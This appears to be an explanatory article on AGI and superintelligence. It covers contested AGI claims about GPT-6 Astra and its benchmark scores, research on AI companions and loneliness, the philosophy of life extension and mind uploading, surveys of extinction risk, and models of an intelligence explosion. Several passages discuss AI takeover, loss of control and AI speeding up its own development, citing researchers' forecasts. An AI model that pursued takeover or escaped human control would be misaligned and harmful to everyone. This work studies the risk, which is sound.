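# Hopes and fears about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, from radical life extension to human extinction

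## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and which hopes and fears attach to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at about human level or better. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Hopes for them include cures for ageing and an end to poverty, while fears include mass unemployment, permanent loss of control over machines, and human extinction. Some AI companies openly pursue one or the other. Koray Kavukcuoglu became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026. In a newspaper interview that November, he said his final goal was AGI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at most tasks, according to Segye Ilbo's *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*.

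### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than that of AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

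In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and many later writers adopted his definition. It concerns only performance, so a superintelligence need not be conscious or work like a brain.

Good measured his machine against the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher standard, defining artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. This standard is much higher because organisations routinely design airliners and run large clinical trials, which no single person can do. Genewein and colleagues also warn that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or upload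 human brains.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts the more accidental history of the term AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on automated weapons and technological risk, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers wanted a book title that would distinguish the machines with general ability they hoped to build from the chess programs and spam filters also called AI. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's article. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*.

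Organizations use the term AGI but disagree on how to measure it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Huxiu, Google DeepMind looks at a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic looks at how far AI accelerates research. One system could meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a model trained on millions of examples of office work might outperform most office workers but still need far more practice than a child to learn an unfamiliar game.

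"Superintelligence" has recently come to be used even more loosely. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that in the autumn of 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk made the same substitution on their companies' earnings calls about a month later. Used this way, the word covers systems already on sale, whether or not they outperform people at anything.

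### Has AGI arrived? The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. But Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

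Much of the argument that followed concerned one test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. Earlier models scored almost zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of spring 2026.

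ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores that Astra received on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools the model can use and what it retains between requests. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that earlier work stays usable. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

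OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure and says that Astra "saturates" the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made the underlying argument in July, reporting that retaining reasoning and condensing context tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument has some merit, because a human player remembers the previous move without writing it down, so a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves arguably measures note-taking as well as intelligence. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage under the minimal conditions too, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is very large on either view. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%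 on the shared interface, so the like-for-like gain is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The harness matters less to the question of AGI than it may seem, because ARC Prize said when it launched the test that even saturating it would not prove AGI. It also wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. But ARC Prize did have to give up its expectation that machines would need far more trial and error than people, even on games they solved. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

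Judging Astra by OpenAI's own definition requires different evidence. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks drawn from paid occupations. OpenAI did publish results for other tests of professional work, including AutomationBench, where it reports that Astra scored 41.4%, well above its predecessor's 18.1% but far from mastery. These figures do not settle whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because a benchmark score is not a comparison with an employee doing the job.

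The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang tied his September statement to a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* records that Huang had earlier in the year defined AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. People who accept every measurement of Astra can therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, version 6.2, which the blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196*.

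### Four hopes, each with its fear

People's hopes and fears about such machines have changed much less than the machines themselves. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the recurring hopes and fears into four pairs.

| Hope | What people hope for | Fear | What people fear |
|---|---|---|---|
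| Immortality | Much longer lives | Inhumanity | Losing one's identity |
| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Becoming redundant |
| Gratification | AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation | People becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | AI turning against people |

In Cave and Dihal's account of each pair, the same imagined technology appears as a hope while the people in the story control it and as a fear once they no longer do. A robot army is the clearest example, because it provides dominance as long as it obeys and becomes an uprising when it stops. Similarly, automation gives leisure to someone who owns the machines and can live from what they produce, while someone whose employer owns them may simply lose a wage. With life extension, choosing which parts of one's own body and mind to alter is different from having others make the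 alterations.

The scheme does not specify who controls the AI, and this matters a great deal. An AI that gives one government dominance is already a disaster for the people that government dominates, even though the government still controls the AI. Some modern fears of catastrophe also do not fit under "uprising". If a small group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen, the result could be as deadly as a revolt of machines.

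A survey of stories and essays records what people have imagined without estimating how likely any of it is. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that these perceptions may be quite detached from the reality of the technology, but argue that they matter because they can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. Two of the fears, alienation and inhumanity, receive less attention in policy debates than unemployment or extinction, and the evidence on them varies greatly in quality.

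### Alienation: AI companions and loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some products, such as Replika, are made for this, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. The hope is that AI companions will give people patient company at any time. The fear is that people who have this company will put less effort into their relationships with each other and become lonelier as a result.

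Randomised trials have begun to test this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a chatbot with a neutral voice or speak to one with an expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly raised loneliness compared with open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

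That last result was the most widely repeated, and it is the one that randomisation does not support. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may just talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of use made anyone lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

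A larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025), adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and followed about 3,500 people, some of them for a month. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, but their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future still grew. A month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health.

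De Freitas and colleagues found more encouraging results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In their experiments, a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with another person and better than watching videos, and the relief recurred through a week of use. Both sets of findings can be true, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely their life is a month later.

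Present evidence does not prove the strong form of the fear, that chatbots make people in general lonelier. There is better evidence that people become attached to chatbots without lasting benefit, which is worrying because the makers earn money from continued use. Four weeks is also a short time for detecting the loss of friendships. Alienation, as the fictions depict it, is a change in what a whole society expects of human company, and a trial that randomises individuals for a month would miss it even if it were under way.

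### Inhumanity: whether a prolonged life would still be one's own

In an old story about René Descartes, retold in an essay on the website Brewminate, the grieving philosopher commissions a clockwork copy of his dead daughter Francine and takes it on a voyage to Sweden. When sailors open the casket and the figure sits up, they throw it overboard. The story is probably apocryphal, but it illustrates the central worry about using technology to defeat death, which is that the result may resemble the person without being the person.

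The worry applies first to very long biological lives. Radical life extension, which means lengthening human lives by decades or centuries, would keep the body continuous, but the mind would go on changing. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), the philosopher David Lewis considered Methuselah, who lived 969 years according to the Bible. If Methuselah's memories and character change so completely that little links him to himself some 137 years earlier (a figure Lewis chose arbitrarily), it is tempting to describe his one body as housing a succession of overlapping persons, none of whom lives very long.

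Bernard Williams turned this into a dilemma in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay on a fictional woman who has taken an elixir and spent three hundred years at the age of 42. Williams argued that an endless life is worth wanting only if I am the one who lives it and it fits the aims I have now. If my character stays fixed, I will eventually have had every experience that could matter to someone with that character, and I will be bored. If my character changes enough to keep life interesting, I have little reason now to care about the person I would become.

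John Martin Fischer answered in 1994 that people do not tire of many pleasures (music, food, love, friendship) if they space them well. A second reply is that a woman of eighty has few of the aims she had at eight, yet nobody regards her childhood self as having died. This seems to be because the changes came gradually and she had some part in them. Williams's argument was about immortality, and it is much weaker against an extra fifty or hundred years of life.

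Uploading a mind would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. It raises the harder problem of whether the person would survive. David Chalmers set out the two main lines of argument in "The Singularity" (2010). One considers a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed. In that case, it is natural to say that the biological person is the original and the digital one is a copy. But if the digital one is a copy then, it is hard to see how destroying the brain during the scan could turn it into the original. On this argument, a person whose brain is destroyed in the scan dies, and something with their memories carries on.

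In the opposing argument, a surgeon replaces one per cent of a patient's brain with an electronic part that does exactly the same job, and the patient wakes up unchanged. Few would say that this patient has died. After a hundred such operations no biological brain remains, and it is hard to say at which operation the person ceased to exist. Chalmers did not claim to have resolved the conflict, though he wrote that he would be willing to upload if he could do it gradually.

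In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is not strict identity but whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you. A good copy has those connections, so readers who accept his argument have much less to fear from uploading, while others may regard it as death. No experiment yet proposed would decide between these views, because the uploaded mind would report having survived in either case.

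A more practical part of this fear is about control. A person who exists as software would depend on whoever runs the computer, who could pause, copy or edit them. That danger would remain even if Parfit were right about everything else.

### Testing an expectation step by step

The claim that "AI will let people live for centuries" is too vague to test until someone lists the steps it requires and what observations would count for or against each. For people alive today, the steps might roughly be that AI becomes better at biomedical research than present scientists, that this research finds ways to slow or reverse ageing, that trials confirm they work in humans, and that the treatments reach patients before those patients die. Evidence can strongly support one step without bearing on the next. For example, a model's ability to prove theorems is relevant to whether AI could outperform scientists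 at biomedical research, but hardly relevant to whether trials would confirm that a treatment works.

The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened, and so on:

P(outcome) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If an outcome requires four steps and each has an 80% chance, the outcome has a probability of about 41%. At 50% each, it falls to about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a story can be less likely than not even when every step in it sounds likely.

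The method can also mislead in the other direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a sceptic can make almost any prediction look impossible by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. The usual mistake is to estimate the probability of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already transformed biology, the later steps are much easier than they look today. A chain of steps also covers only one route to an outcome. Human extinction could come about through AI that escapes control or through people who misuse AI that obeys them, and if a step in the first route fails, the second is still possible.

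The steps depend on particular abilities, and can often be described without the label AGI. A forecast about wages depends on whether AI can do paid work more cheaply than people, which is close to OpenAI's definition. A forecast about ageing depends on AI that is good at biology, and such a system might not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

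## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

Most published expectations about AI give a date or a probability for a whole outcome, such as AGI or human extinction, and leave out the steps that would lead to it. They come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of practised forecasters, interviews with prominent individuals and opinion polls. Two of these estimates can look comparable even though the people who gave them answered quite different questions.

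### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the top AI conferences. The paper on the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper. AI Impacts asks separately when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

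The table shows the years by which respondents, as a group, thought each development had a 50% chance of happening. Most of the dates come from an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and a review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

| Year of survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations automatable |
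|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, long before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 date is already an old estimate.

The best-known result of the series is respondents' estimate of the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would mean that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. A year later, according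 to Portfolio, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

When AI Impacts asked the same researchers about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. They split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress.

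Other surveys give a similar order of worries. University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. These results are consistent with the 10% median, because a researcher can believe that extinction has a one in ten chance and still worry more about something more likely or sooner.

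Researchers' views may have changed considerably since 2024. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% thought that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to be strong evidence.

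### Forecasting panels and platforms

People who build AI have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that combines AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in past forecasting contests. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026.

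These dates apply only if most of the panel's members agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that beat nine in ten lawyers but only half of architects would not qualify.

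On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, the dates are much earlier. In late July 2026, they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Metaculus decides such questions by whether a system passes a fixed list of tests, and the list for the later date includes robotics. Passing a list of tests is probably easier than outperforming skilled professionals in every desk job, which may explain much of the gap. Some of the gap may also be real disagreement about the speed of progress, since Metaculus forecasters and the Institute's panel are different people.

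In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. This is a forecast of a serious accident or attack, and a single plane crash could kill enough people to qualify. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative's panel of more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, if developers add no further safeguards. Both figures could be reported as the chance of an AI catastrophe, although they cover different death tolls and periods.

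### Individual estimates of catastrophe

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public warning. Other researchers soon gave their own estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records those of Hubinger, Irving and Williams. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton's from a BBC interview. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives Christiano's estimate, and TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) gives LeCun's view.

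| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
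| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government | Six months | "A reasonable chance" |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | An unstoppable AI takeover | None stated | No number; he considers the risk overblown |

An average of these answers would have no clear meaning. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, it would reach 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³). Unless Hubinger thinks the danger will pass after ten years, he is therefore considerably more pessimistic than an AI Impacts respondent who gave 10% for a broader event with no deadline. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown. Someone who accepted that figure, but thought such measures had an even chance of being adopted and would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%.

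The disaster Christiano describes could kill millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover. But in September he also wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he predicted that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. His reasoning depends mainly on how fast AI is now speeding up its own development. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

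Hinton acknowledged that little supports his figure, saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it". LeCun disagrees partly about which danger matters most. He thinks the biggest is that a few actors will capture AI and control what everyone reads.

Differences in question wording do not explain all of the spread in estimates. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic experts about the same risk, extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said too little is known to give any estimate. Sarma and colleagues found similar disagreement among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

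### What the public expects

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles, 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. These answers give little indication of the probability each person had in mind, because one person may call a 15% risk "somewhat likely" and another may reserve the phrase for 60%.

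A year later, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This shows broad support for the aim of regulation, but people who want AI under human control may still reject a particular law once they hear its drawbacks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

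Concern extends beyond the United States. In November 2026, an online poll asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 18% chose "definitely justified" and 41% "rather justified", while 31% thought the fears exaggerated. The share who considered them justified rose with age, from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among those over 60.

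In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, according to Portfolio. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs.

People may not want the most ambitious of those advances, a much longer life. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. For themselves, 38% said they would want such treatments and 56% said they would not, but 68% thought most other people would. Pew did not specify that the extra decades would be healthy, and the survey predates the current wave of AI, so it is weak evidence of what people would choose if a safe treatment existed.

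### How far the numbers can be trusted

Small changes in a question can have large effects on the answers. The 2024 respondents put the automation of all occupations 56 years after high-level machine intelligence, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Answers also depend on how the survey asks for a date. According to the AI Impacts wiki, some respondents name the year in which a milestone will have a given probability, while others give its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

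Answers to the extinction question also depend on its wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a version that specified the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, although a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and compares four versions of the question, whose medians all fell between 5% and 10%. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that questions worded this way promote the idea of an existential threat.

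Careless retelling also distorts these figures. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the newest median was a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The question the researchers answered also covered permanent disempowerment, so they may think extinction alone is less likely than 10%.

A second difficulty is that most people invited to these surveys do not reply. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to about 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never open such a survey. Grace and colleagues checked for response bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics such as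 career stage, but it does not show how worried the non-respondents are. The surveys could also understate concern. AI Impacts warns that its sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less, and some of the most alarming recent estimates have come from those companies.

Self-selection can strongly affect survey answers. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event on the subject a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their average answer before the event began was 50.5%.

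More estimates are useful only if they are independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The median was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The models learned from human writing that very likely included discussion of the earlier surveys, so their agreement with the researchers adds almost no evidence.

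Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against past cases, and the dates forecast for AGI have not yet arrived. Some narrower predictions can already be checked, and several were too cautious. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every round, by twelve years between 2022 and 2023 alone. A good forecaster's estimates should move later about as often as earlier, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now.

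The Forecasting Research Institute similarly wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is some reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of extinction risk. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but the risk also depends on whether advanced AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it. Experts who underestimate the speed of progress may still be right about those two questions.

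## How AI that does AI research could lead to superintelligence

Most predictions that superintelligence will soon follow AGI, such as Paul Christiano's forecast of an early takeover, assume that AI will rapidly speed up its own development. AI systems would do AI research that produces better software, which would then do more research, in a loop that many writers call recursive self-improvement. The loop could consist of a program rewriting its own code, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it can also run through a whole company, with people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres all contributing.

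I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Progress might instead get one large boost when AI takes over all the research, then slow again as improvements become harder to find. Researchers are divided about this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues described an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct in the 41–60% band, as in 2016.

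### A simple model of the loop

"Software" here covers everything that improves AI without extra chips, including training algorithms, data and better ways of using a finished model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that software improvements already cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by about two thirds a year. Companies also spend about 2.5 times as much on chips each year as the year before, and chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar. Together, these trends raise "effective compute", computing power adjusted for software efficiency, about tenfold a year.

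The simplest model of an intelligence explosion holds the number of chips fixed and considers software alone. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which means all the research anyone has ever done on the problem. If AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes the following multiple of the time the previous one took:

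2^((1−r)/r)

The formula combines two effects. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because researchers find the easy ideas first. But the workforce is now twice as large, so the time required is multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which equals the formula.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for the tenth doubling, compared with the first |
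|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 0.35 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times | the same | the same |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 14.5 times |

If the first doubling took three months, the tenth would take about one month with r at 1.2 and more than three and a half years with r at 0.7. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on whether r is above or below 1, and nobody knows which it is. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a median estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They started with data on how much research past efficiency gains required, then used their judgement to adjust the estimate for shortages of computing power and for AI becoming smarter.

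Their own formula is slightly more general, with the exponent p(1/r − 1), and matches the simple formula when p = 1. The factor p is below 1 when extra researchers duplicate each other's work or when extra thinking is only part of what research needs. With p at 0.5 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but less sharply.

Models of this kind treat better software as a larger workforce of the same quality. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Real AI systems would probably also use some of their research to become more intelligent, so these models may understate what would happen.

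### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

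How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI researchers depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it partly can. If thinking and computing power matter equally in their model, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would do ten times as much research. If instead every advance needs a fixed amount of experimenting, the extra researchers would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, using AI companies' past behaviour, was inconclusive. Past data may also be a poor guide, since no company has yet had far more researchers than it could supply with chips.

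Some improvements in algorithms bring large benefits only in very large training runs. If that is generally true, even brilliant new algorithms would eventually stop helping unless the supply of chips also grew.

Progress could also stall because AI is good at only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls by only about half, because the other process needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and progress then depends on the parts it has not sped up.

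Davidson and Houlden try to account for several of these limits in a simulation. It begins when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would at first make software progress about eight times faster (range 2 to 32). Software could then improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. In the model, r falls as software approaches those limits, until progress stops.

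The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into one year is about 20%. Davidson and Houlden say they put little faith in the specific numbers, and the scenario assumes that nobody pauses development to check that new systems are safe. The middle of their range is still informative because debates about the intelligence explosion often consider only a takeoff within days or no acceleration at all.

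### Three types of intelligence explosion

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI could also design and build them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens as AI takes over more of the supply chain.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
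|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Many months, to produce a stock of new chips | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | AI research, chip design, and building and running chip factories | Years, to build factories | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

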